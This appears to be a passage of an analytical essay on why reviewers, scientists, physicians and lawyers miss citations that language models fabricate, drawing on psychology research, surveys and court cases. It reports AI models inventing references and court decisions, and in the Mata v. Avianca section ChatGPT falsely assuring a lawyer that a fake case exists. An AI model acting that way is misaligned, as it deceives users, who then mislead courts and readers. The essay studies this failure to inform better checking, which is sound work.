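The difference comes from the ratio f/r. Looking right multiplies the odds that a reference is invented by 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, whereas a successful lookup multiplies them by 0.02/0.97, or about 0.02. These multipliers are the same at any base rate. If half the references in a list pasted straight from a model are invented, one that looks right still has a 48% chance of being invented, compared with 2% for one that a lookup finds.

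The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 90% figure. An expert who recognised half of all invented references on sight would bring the 1.8% down to about 1%. To do as well as the lookup, the expert would have to reject about 98% of invented references while accepting 98% of real ones.

The lookup figure depends on how carefully the reader compares the details. Say 30% of the invented references have an identifier that leads to some real paper. If the reader only clicks the link, about 0.6% of the references that pass would be invented, which is fifteen times the lookup figure.

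Suspicion is also weaker evidence of fabrication than it feels. In this example, more than 90% of the references that look wrong are real, because real references far outnumber fabricated ones. Experts may add to these false alarms by expecting to find faults. In *Don't overthink it*, a study of people checking business process diagrams for errors, experts reported more errors that weren't there than novices did. Even a failed lookup is only a reason to investigate, since 60% of the references that fail in this example are real.

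### Why three readers may do little better than one

Asking more people to read a reference list helps less if they all miss the same entries. Take a separate example in which 80% of fabrications look typical and nobody catches these by eye, while each reader catches 90% of the rest. One reader catches 18% of all fabrications and misses 82%. The share that three readers miss is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10³ = 0.8002

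or about 80%. Someone who knew only the 82% figure, and assumed that the readers' misses were independent, would expect three readers to miss 0.82³, or about 55%. Statisticians would say that the misses are correlated: the readers fail on the same items, so extra readers add less protection than their number suggests. Even a hundred readers couldn't get below 80%.

The result is different if readers miss fabrications because they don't check the references. Suppose each of three readers picks 18% of the references at random and looks them up without error. Each reader still misses 82% of the fabrications, but the misses are independent, so only 55% get past all three. In practice readers probably skip some of the same entries, such as those near the end of a long list, so the true figure would be higher. Extra readers should still help more when fabrications are missed because nobody checked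 them than when they are missed because they look convincing.

### Errors that people read and still miss

Psychologists have known since 1981 that people overlook errors they have the knowledge to catch. The best-known example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People usually answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, by Erickson and Mattson. They warned people that some questions might be distorted, and people still answered 52.3% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement began with the wrong name. Putting the name first drew attention to the error, but people still missed it 26.5% of the time.

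People can miss errors even when they know the right answer. In *Fact or Fake?*, Fazio (2020) describes a study in which Duke University undergraduates missed the error in 41% of distorted questions, counting only students who could later give the right answer, for example that Noah took the animals. Fazio calls this "knowledge neglect" and argues that people assume most of what they read is true, so they accept anything close enough without searching their memory.

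People miss the error even though they read the wrong word. If they were skipping it, they would spend less time on it when they missed the error. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) discuss experiments that recorded how long people spent on each word, and if anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error. So a person can read something, know enough to see that it's wrong, and still not notice.

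The illusion depends heavily on how close the wrong word is in meaning to the right one (Beucler, 2025). Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom people associate with water. Chimeric references are often close to real ones in the same way. The false ContrastiveMix entry, for instance, kept the real paper's conference and its general subject, mixed languages.

People who know a subject well miss fewer errors in it, but they still miss some. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields and asked them to watch for errors as they answered. One history question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students caught more errors in their own field than in the other, and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they missed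 some even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. The Conversation gives an example from biology: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" Some biology students tried to answer it, though fewer than the history students did.

Cantor and Marsh's study is probably the best laboratory evidence that experts compare what they read with a rough expectation. The graduate students in it were specialists, if junior ones, and the bold type makes it unlikely that they overlooked the words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by shortcuts, because the shortcuts usually work.

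*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports two experiments in which people noticed more errors in questions when the font was hard to read. The neat, uniform formatting of reference lists might make errors harder to notice. But people also answered more of the questions without errors incorrectly when the font was hard to read, so using such a font isn't a simple remedy.

All these errors contradict something the reader already knows. Like someone who knows the story of Noah, an expert who remembers who wrote ContrastiveMix might or might not notice the wrong names. But a wholly invented reference has no real paper to contradict, so the expert has to notice that they have never heard of it.

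### Feeling familiar with things that don't exist

People often claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 specific terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, the same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography.

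Invented terms may seem familiar because they resemble real ones. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, gives the example of "meta-toxin", an invented biology term that resembles real words such as "metabolic". A reader who feels sure that they know biology may mistake this resemblance for a memory of the term. If so, a model's invented references should seem very familiar, because the model builds them almost entirely from familiar parts.

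Some people might have been showing off, so the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be invented. The warning made them more willing to say they had never heard of a term. But those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed to know more of the invented terms than the others did. General warnings about false references might therefore make all readers more cautious without removing the extra risk for confident ones.

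The last experiment tested whether confidence itself causes overclaiming. The researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz thought they knew more geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon. Washington, the neighbouring state, has a real Cashmere, so this item was something like a chimeric reference. A short quiz can't have taught them much, so the effect must have come from feeling knowledgeable.

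This is not the same as being an expert, and Fradera's title blurs the difference. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning later combined 17 studies and found that people who actually know more about a topic overclaim modestly less, according to a summary in the journal OBHDP (2024). *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review across several disciplines, similarly found that people who counted as experts because of their experience or job title typically overestimated themselves, while results were mixed for those who counted as experts because of their knowledge. A senior reviewer usually has both the knowledge and the confidence, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

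The overclaiming experiments may understate the problem, because participants overclaimed only if they said they knew an invented term. A reviewer who thinks "I must have missed that one" can let a fabricated reference through without claiming to know it.

### False memories of typical items

Experts can also remember seeing things they didn't see. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) showed 40 undergraduates eleven animal names that are also names of professional American football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and falcons, for one second each. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students wrote down as many names as they could remember. They then took a 30-question football quiz, and the researchers split them at the median score into 20 who knew more and 20 who knew less.

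The students who knew more about football correctly recalled more of the names. They also more often "recalled" three team names that were not on the list: eagles, panthers and cardinals. Football knowledge accounted for about 36% of the variation in correct recall and 14% of the variation in false recall, so the benefit was larger than the harm. The two groups did equally well on a control list of body parts, which suggests that the football group didn't just have better memories or guess more freely.

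False recall was slightly more common for body parts than for animals. This makes sense if familiarity causes false recall, since everyone knows a great deal about body parts. The experiment is small and uses only three absent names, but Castel and colleagues cite similar results. In a recognition test, baseball experts were more likely than others to think they had seen baseball-related items that were new. Recognition is closer than recall to what a reader does with a reference list. In a study by Baird, people who knew about investment recalled more of the investment words they had studied, but also falsely recalled more that they hadn't. Pansky, Oren and colleagues (2018) call these people "investment experts", but Castel and colleagues describe them as business students.

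These results apply only partly to references. The Philadelphia Eagles are a real team, and a football fan has seen the name many times, but not on that list. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, question whether such errors count against expertise and describe them as apparent confusion about the source of a memory. That could explain why a chimeric reference seems familiar when it includes a real author's name that the reader knows from elsewhere, but it explains less about a paper whose title and authors are all invented.

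An Irish experiment comes closer, because it included events that never happened. University College Dublin's *Knowing too much* describes how 489 people ranked seven subjects, including football, politics and science, from most to least interesting. They then read four news items about their favourite subject and four about their least favourite, with one fictional item in each set, and said which events they remembered. People remembered more real events from their favourite subject, but also had more false memories about it. In PsyPost, one of the researchers writes that strong interest in a topic can double the chance of a false memory about it. Interest isn't the same as expertise, though people usually know more about subjects they like.

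Expertise helps most when something is out of the ordinary. Schill, Wolfe and Brady (2021), in *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness*, found that abnormal medical images were easier to remember than normal ones, but only for experts. The abnormal images presumably didn't stand out to novices. This fits the typicality argument. An expert should be good at catching an invented reference that has an implausible journal or an author from the wrong field, but much worse at catching one whose details are all ordinary.

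### When fabrications are rare

Before language models, a reviewer could read thousands of references without seeing an invented one. People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare, and radiologists have this problem when they look for breast cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

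Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old scans, 50 of which showed cancer, into the radiologists' normal work, keeping cancer rare at about 1% of all scans. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were therefore visible to people with the right training, since each was found by at least one of the six and seven were found by all six.

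The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, and they read the scans in one sitting of about three hours. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Experiments that vary only how rare the targets are also find that people miss more of them when they are rarer. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

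In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many questions contained an error and found that people were better at catching errors when there were more of them. A test in which half the references are fake may therefore overstate how well readers catch fakes in ordinary work, where fakes are rarer.

When fabricated references are rare, readers may leave some unchecked and accept others that they do check. People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner, so they never look at some of the targets. They also become less willing to call a doubtful item a target. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be chance. Eye-tracking studies can separate the two kinds of miss. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*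 cites evidence that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer, while in the rest, the radiologist looked there but didn't report it. This research gives no equivalent figure for reference lists, but trained people clearly make both kinds of miss in their own jobs.

Attempts to correct the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done improved detection, but it also increased false alarms. Searching in pairs may have failed because both people tended to miss the same targets, and partners may also have relied on each other to look. The equivalent of the bursts in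 peer review would be planting known fakes in reference lists, which would take reviewers' time and probably lead them to question more real papers.

### Can experts notice that a paper is missing?

The strongest reason to doubt that a familiar look misleads experts is that they know the real literature. Someone who has read everything on a narrow topic can conclude from an unfamiliar title that the paper doesn't exist. Experts also know facts that don't fit a fabricated citation, such as that two supposed co-authors work on unrelated problems. A researcher who finds their own name on a paper they didn't write will not be fooled, however typical it looks.

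How far unfamiliarity helps depends on how much of the literature the expert knows. Suppose the base rate is again 2%, and the expert never mistakes an invented paper for one they have read. If they know a share k of the real papers that people cite on the topic, the chance that an unfamiliar reference is invented is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − k))

An expert who knows 95% of these papers should treat an unfamiliar reference as 29% likely to be invented, so it is worth looking up. For an expert who knows 26% of them, the probability is only 2.7%.

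Experts' estimates of their own knowledge give some support to the lower value of k. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, experts put their own knowledge of their discipline at 25.9% on average, compared with 16.2% for novices. A discipline is much broader than the topic of one paper, so reviewers may know a much larger share of their own specialty. But papers also cite work from neighbouring fields for methods or background, and reviewers are likely to know little about that work.

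Models tend to invent references to supposedly recent or obscure papers, where experts' knowledge of the literature is weakest. Experts don't expect to know every recent paper, so a reference they don't recognize could easily be real. Not recognizing a paper is therefore a better sign of fabrication in narrow topics with an older, settled literature.

### Evidence from AI-made faces

None of these experiments used references written by a language model, so they test the psychological steps of the argument but don't measure how often experts accept invented references. Researchers invented the finance terms and football names, which may have been more or less convincing than ones a model would invent. Studies of professionals reading AI text and reference lists give more direct evidence.

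Research on AI-made faces offers a closer parallel. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants saw one face at a time, either a photograph or an AI-made image, and had up to ten seconds to decide whether it was real. The 63 super-recognizers did better than two groups of ordinary participants, who identified 31% and 30% of the AI-made faces, but they still identified only 41%.

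Gray and colleagues gave super-recognizers and ordinary participants about five minutes of training, showing them typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and giving them feedback on ten practice faces. Both groups improved by about the same amount, which suggests that the super-recognizers' advantage came from something other than spotting these flaws. Teaching reviewers to notice flaws such as "Firstname Lastname" might help in the same way, but only with references that have them.

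An earlier study found that people judged AI-made faces to be real more often than genuine photographs. It attributed this to the software producing unusually average faces, which people find familiar. That is very close to the typicality argument, but newer evidence complicates it. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, published in 2026, found that people judged real faces to be real more often than AI-made ones. It used a newer kind of image generator and a more racially diverse set of faces, and the real faces were less distinctive than the AI-made ones. It also cites evidence that being close to the average doesn't reliably make an AI-made face look real. Whether a fake looks typical may therefore depend on the system that made it, and results from one generation of language models may not hold for the next.

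## Studies of professionals reading AI text and reference lists

Researchers have watched scientists and doctors check text that a language model wrote, and have asked peer reviewers how they treat reference lists. These studies can give some idea of whether readers examined a false detail before accepting it. Most are small, and in several the errors were not in references.

### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

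Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about research papers. It picks out relevant sentences and passes them to a language model, with instructions to cite a source for its answers and not to invent anything. Scientists then judged its answers about papers they had written.

In the first phase, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on every answer, and the team sorted the errors into seven categories. When a question covered several papers, the system often invented citation details, giving a real paper the wrong DOI, journal or list of authors. In one reference it got a single author's name right and the rest wrong, much like the references with invented co-authors in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. It also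 cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

Some technical details were false too. One scientist asked about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and explained the wrong kind of sound source. The answer was internally consistent, and someone from another field might well have believed it.

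In the second phase, ten other scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, tested the list. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions about them, and then read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud. They first commented freely, then worked through more than 30 questions based on the error types. One of these questions asked whether all the information in a citation was correct.

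Before they saw these questions, the scientists were thorough about almost everything except the citations. All ten compared the answers with their papers, and as a group they were exacting about numbers, tables and equations. Only one set out to check whether the citations were right. Others came across wrong ones by chance, such as the scientist who noticed a mistake in their own name. This is how many of the ten reported some of the errors in each part of the session:

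| Kind of error | Commenting freely | With the list of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues' table counts eight scientists who found invented citation details with the list, but their text names only five. Even if the count is five, the number of scientists who found this kind of error rose more than for any other kind.

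Most of these scientists seem to have missed the false citations because they hadn't examined them. They learned nothing new about their papers between the two parts of the session, and the list only showed them where to look. Rereading the answers without the list might also have turned up more errors, and the study had no control group to rule this out. But the list also covered terms and numbers, and nobody reported invented ones in the second part. There may have been few to find, but the study has no independent count of the errors in the answers, so it can't confirm this or give a miss rate.

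The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't know models invent citation details, and that checking them takes too long in a timed session. Unfamiliarity with language models can't have been the whole reason, because seven of the ten already used them, three regularly for scholarly work. One scientist who used the list to find citation errors remarked that models produce the most probable next word instead of indicating that they lack an answer. But someone can know this and still not expect a model to garble the citation of a paper it has been given.

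The study provides much less evidence about references that convince a reader who does examine them. The system was supposed to draw only on the papers it was given, so many of its citations would have been to the scientists' own work. Scientists can check a citation of their own paper from memory nearly as well as by looking it up. Peer reviewers usually can't do that with other people's work, so a list of questions would probably help them less unless it directed them to a database.

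Knowing the subject did help when the scientists read closely. One of them asked the system what a diffractive optic is, and the answer was that it works through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The scientist pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name implies. Three of the ten scientists reported invented technical content of this kind without being asked about it.

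All ten scientists came from one research centre, and the researchers recruited them through internal contacts. The team used Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model from late 2023, partly because it could run on their own computers. Newer models almost never cite a paper outside the list they are given, so a current system would probably leave fewer false citations to find. Its users might also have less reason to look for them. The scientists found the long list of questions tiring, so people probably would not go through it for every answer.

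### What reviewers look for in a reference list

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their own habits and reported that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly. The figure comes from the question "When reviewing a paper, do you explicitly check the Reference section?" Of the 30 people who answered, 7 said they check it carefully, 18 said they skim it and 5 said they don't check it. The 76.7% combines the last two groups, so most of the people it counts do skim the list.

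What reviewers look for in a reference list matters as much as whether they look. When asked what they look for, 28 picked missing related work, ten picked whether the papers exist, ten picked whether the details are correct, and five picked excessive self-citation. A reviewer looking for missing work scans the list for a few expected papers and pays little attention to the other entries, which would include any invented reference. The reviewer may see the invented reference but isn't convinced by it, having never considered whether it was real.

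Two reviewers said they frequently click on a DOI in a submission to verify that the paper exists, 13 said they do so occasionally, 9 rarely and 6 never. Clicking alone would not expose a fabricated citation that uses another paper's real DOI.

Xu and colleagues also report that 24 of the 30 reviewers (80%) had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. The fakes may have been convincing, the reviewers may not have looked, or there may have been none to find. If one submission in 50 contains a fake, a reviewer who has handled 20 submissions has about a one in three chance of having received one that does. The researchers didn't ask how many papers each reviewer had handled, so this result is weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

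The numbers are also imprecise. For a random sample of 30, a result of 76.7% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 59% to 88%, and this sample was not random. The researchers posted a link on social media and emailed 300 people picked at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. They received 97 replies in total. Of the 94 they kept, 60 came from people with no more than five peer-reviewed papers, including 14 with none. People who care about citations were probably more likely to take part, and people tend to exaggerate how careful they are. Both would make the true share of thorough reviewers even lower than the survey suggests. More experienced reviewers might be more or less thorough.

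Reviewers may skim references because they see checking them as mainly the authors' job. Of the 94 respondents, 86 said that authors are primarily responsible for verifying that references are genuine, and only three said reviewers are. This is reasonable, since authors choose the references, but a fabrication they miss will often reach a reviewer who doesn't think of finding it as part of the job.

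The survey's best-known figure is that 41.5% of the 94 authors had at some time pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content. BibTeX is a file format in which many scientists store their references. The figure combines 26 authors who did this rarely with 13 (13.8%) who did it often. The question didn't ask about entries from a language model. Most people who named their main source of reference details chose the "Cite" button on Google Scholar, a search engine for research. An entry copied from there may contain errors, but it normally describes something in an index.

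Seventy-five people who used AI tools for research answered other questions about AI. Fifteen said they used the tools to fill a gap where they needed a citation. This is probably the riskiest use, because the writer has already made the claim and wants a reference to put after it. Six asked an AI tool whether a paper exists. Thirteen had cited AI-suggested papers without reading the full text, and five of them had done so often.

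The survey also asked what people do when an AI tool gives them a reference whose title, authors, year and venue all look correct. Sixty-five of the 75 said they always verify it elsewhere, and one said they verify it only if it seems suspicious. If these answers were accurate, very few invented references would get into papers because they looked right to the author.

Xu and colleagues suspect that people over-reported their diligence, because so many claimed to verify AI references while 41.5% admitted to pasting entries unchecked. Both answers could be true, since someone could check references from AI but paste entries from Google Scholar without checking them. The researchers included a consistency check, but it removed only the three people who said they often paste entries unchecked and also strongly agreed that they verify every field.

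People's reactions to a broken link are perhaps more revealing, because no answer is obviously the virtuous one. When an AI tool gives a citation with a broken link or DOI, 45 of the 75 assume that the paper exists and look for it by hand, 24 assume that the tool invented it and discard it, and two keep the citation but delete the DOI. So most people blame the link rather than the reference, even though 31 of the 75 said they often or very often encounter invented papers when they ask a chatbot for references. Looking for the paper by hand is sensible, provided they drop the reference if they can't find it. Deleting the DOI removes one of the few clues a later reader could have used to spot an invented paper.

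In their discussion, Xu and colleagues write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than those who didn't. None of the survey's 40 questions measured this, so it is best to disregard the claim.

### Errors in text that professionals had to approve

Unlike reviewers, doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages have to approve the whole text before it goes out. Biro and colleagues tested how well they do this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites took part in a simulation. They received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

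Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited.

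At least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. It is hard to believe that those four edited the text without reading it. The physicians who changed nothing may have read the draft and approved it, or may barely have looked at it, and a record of edits can't distinguish the two. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that professionals can read an AI text, know enough to correct it, and still leave an error in. Of these studies, it comes closest to showing that a technical error can look right to experts in the way a convincing fabricated reference does.

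However, some errors were easier to see than others. The misspelled medicine was visible on the page, like a wrong name in an author list. The vaccination advice had presumably been right once, so a doctor might have remembered it as correct. The replies about the blood clot and the sick child didn't need to look wrong by themselves, so the physician had to go back to the patient's message and form a separate opinion. Only five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis. A wholly invented reference is similarly hard to catch because nothing in it needs to look wrong.

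After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less watchful when a tool is usually right, as this one was in 14 of the 18 drafts. The other four drafts, or 22%, were faulty. Fabrications are normally much rarer than that in a published paper's reference list, so readers might be even less alert there if rarity affects them as it affects radiologists. But the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

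Physicians catch some errors in practice. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a large study of an online patient portal where AI drafts physicians' replies. The study found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can add to physicians' editing. However, the time they spend on corrections reflects the errors they notice and does not measure the ones that reach patients.

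### How many planted errors reviewers found before AI

Peer reviewers missed most of the serious errors in test papers long before anyone used a language model to write one. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The test papers were three published reports of medical trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The researchers removed the authors' names and added nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they also added five minor errors and that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

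On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, so they missed about 67% to 71%. This is close to the physicians' rate, but that is probably a coincidence, because the tasks and the errors were so different.

The spread of the results is informative as well. For the paper with the lowest average, 2.58 errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and finding one had made no difference to finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most

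√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.36

where 0.287 is the average share of errors found (2.58/9). Reviewers therefore differed from one another by more than luck can explain. Some must have read more carefully or known more about trials than others, but these numbers can't show which. So it isn't possible to say how many of the errors the reviewers had failed to read and how many they had read and accepted.

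*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers assessed a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Few reviewers would skip a paper's conclusions, so most of those who missed this had probably read the relevant passages.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of invented references than this baseline suggests. They missed about two thirds of the major errors even though they see checking a paper's methods and conclusions as their job, and most reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues only skim the references. Reading the reference list as closely as the methods would help with entries they now skip, but the old experiments suggest that they would still miss many errors by reading alone.

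Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. The list of questions at NASA seemed to have a much larger effect on citations, but the comparison is loose because that study had ten participants and no control group. A possible reason for the difference is that the list specified exactly what to check, whereas a reviewer can get better at judging trials in general without ever looking at the references.

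### Telling a model's writing from a doctor's

None of these studies asked specialists to sort real references from invented ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar test by Kaur and colleagues that used whole messages. In it, 49 health professionals judged who had written each of the replies to 20 patient messages. Doctors had written half of the replies and GPT-3.5 the other half. The professionals correctly identified 73% of the AI replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies.

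So the professionals could tell the difference to some extent, but they attributed about 62% of all the replies to AI, when the true share was half. People who know that a machine wrote some of the texts may attribute too many of them to it. A reviewer who treated references this way would question half of the genuine ones.

The formula for judging references by eye also applies here. The professionals judged 27% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors' replies to be written by a doctor. When they thought a doctor had written a reply, the chance that it came from AI was 0.27/(0.27 + 0.50), or about 35%, down from 50% before they read it. Reading the replies helped, but far less than a lookup can help with a reference.

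Recognising a model's style also differs from finding its mistakes. The professionals rated the AI replies as more readable and empathetic than the doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy. The tone and length of a reply to a patient can reveal its author, but a reference gives readers much less evidence because it contains only a few names, a title and some numbers in a fixed format.

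## Court cases: who accepted the invented authorities and who found them out

When someone notices an invented decision in a court filing, the judge usually orders the lawyers to explain it, often under oath. Their explanations are the most detailed records of what professionals did with fabricated citations in real work, but some deserve more trust than others because the lawyers face a penalty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Lawyers who admit they checked nothing are therefore confessing to a violation, which makes the admission fairly believable. The claim that a convincing fake deceived them deserves less trust because it serves as an excuse.

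### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), describes how Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue the point, then to "provide case law", then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up decisions that supported him.

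Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but looked at none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers did look. In March 2023 they told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. The court searched too, failed to find several of them and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed the affidavit that went with them. Castel examined three of these "decisions" in detail:

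| Invented decision | Court and year it gave | What the law report has there | A mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | *J.D. v. Azar*, D.C. Circuit, 2019 | A claim over a man's death turns into a claim by a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* | Second Circuit, 1999 | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, Third Circuit, 1999 | It applies a treaty on international flights to a crash between Denver and Colorado Springs |
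| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | Federal trial court in Washington, D.C., 2012 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, same court and year | It confuses Washington, D.C., with Washington state and cites itself as a precedent |

All three citations lead to real decisions from the right year, and the *Petersen* citation also leads to the right court. *Varghese* named three real appeals judges, although one of them sat on a different court. A lawyer who read these citations without looking them up would have had little reason to doubt them.

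The texts were much less convincing. Castel found some features that were "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions", but he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", and the opinion broke off without a conclusion. The opinions were easier to expose than the citations, at least in 2023, because a model has many more chances to contradict itself in a long opinion than in a citation. Newer models write far more coherently, so a lawyer can't count on finding such mistakes now.

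Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, but when he looked for *Varghese*, he couldn't find it. He told the court that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." He had never used ChatGPT before and took it for a kind of search engine, so a failed lookup would have suggested to him a gap in the record rather than a fake case. By May, Avianca's lawyers, the court and Schwartz himself had all failed to find cases, and Castel did not believe that Schwartz still thought they were real.

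Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The model produced this answer in the same way as it had produced the case, so the answer was not independent confirmation. In May Schwartz presented the exchange as an assurance that he had relied on, but in June he said he had asked only after becoming suspicious, and that the answer confirmed his doubts about ChatGPT. Castel treated the changed account as evidence of bad faith, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

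In the June statement, Schwartz also said the cases had seemed genuine because they had captions, the names of judges from the right places, detailed facts, and legal analysis that sounded authentic. But *Mata* is weak evidence that fakes convince specialists, because Castel found Schwartz misleading and Schwartz was not an expert in the subject. He had practised only in state courts, and his own lawyers said he was completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question.

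### Citations that decided the argument

Michael Wilner, a retired judge, described being convinced by a brief that cited invented cases. A court had appointed him special master in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in California, to handle part of the case on its behalf. The plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief arguing that the insurer should hand over internal documents. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner writes that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist.

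The brief also contained a long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real decision. According to the quotation, an insurer's internal notes are not confidential unless a lawyer wrote or requested them, which was almost exactly what the plaintiff needed. Wilner opened the decision on Westlaw and found no such passage. He writes that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities, looked them up to learn more, and came close to citing the false material in an order.

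By his own account, an experienced judge examined invented authorities and believed them. He discovered they were fake when he tried to read them out of interest, not to check that they existed. A judge who may rely on a decision has a reason to read it, so a fabrication that supports the central argument has a high risk of being discovered, however convincing it looks.

The citations convinced the judge, but nobody at the two law firms that filed the brief had checked them. A lawyer at Ellis George had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a very large firm. They copied the research into the brief without asking where it came from.

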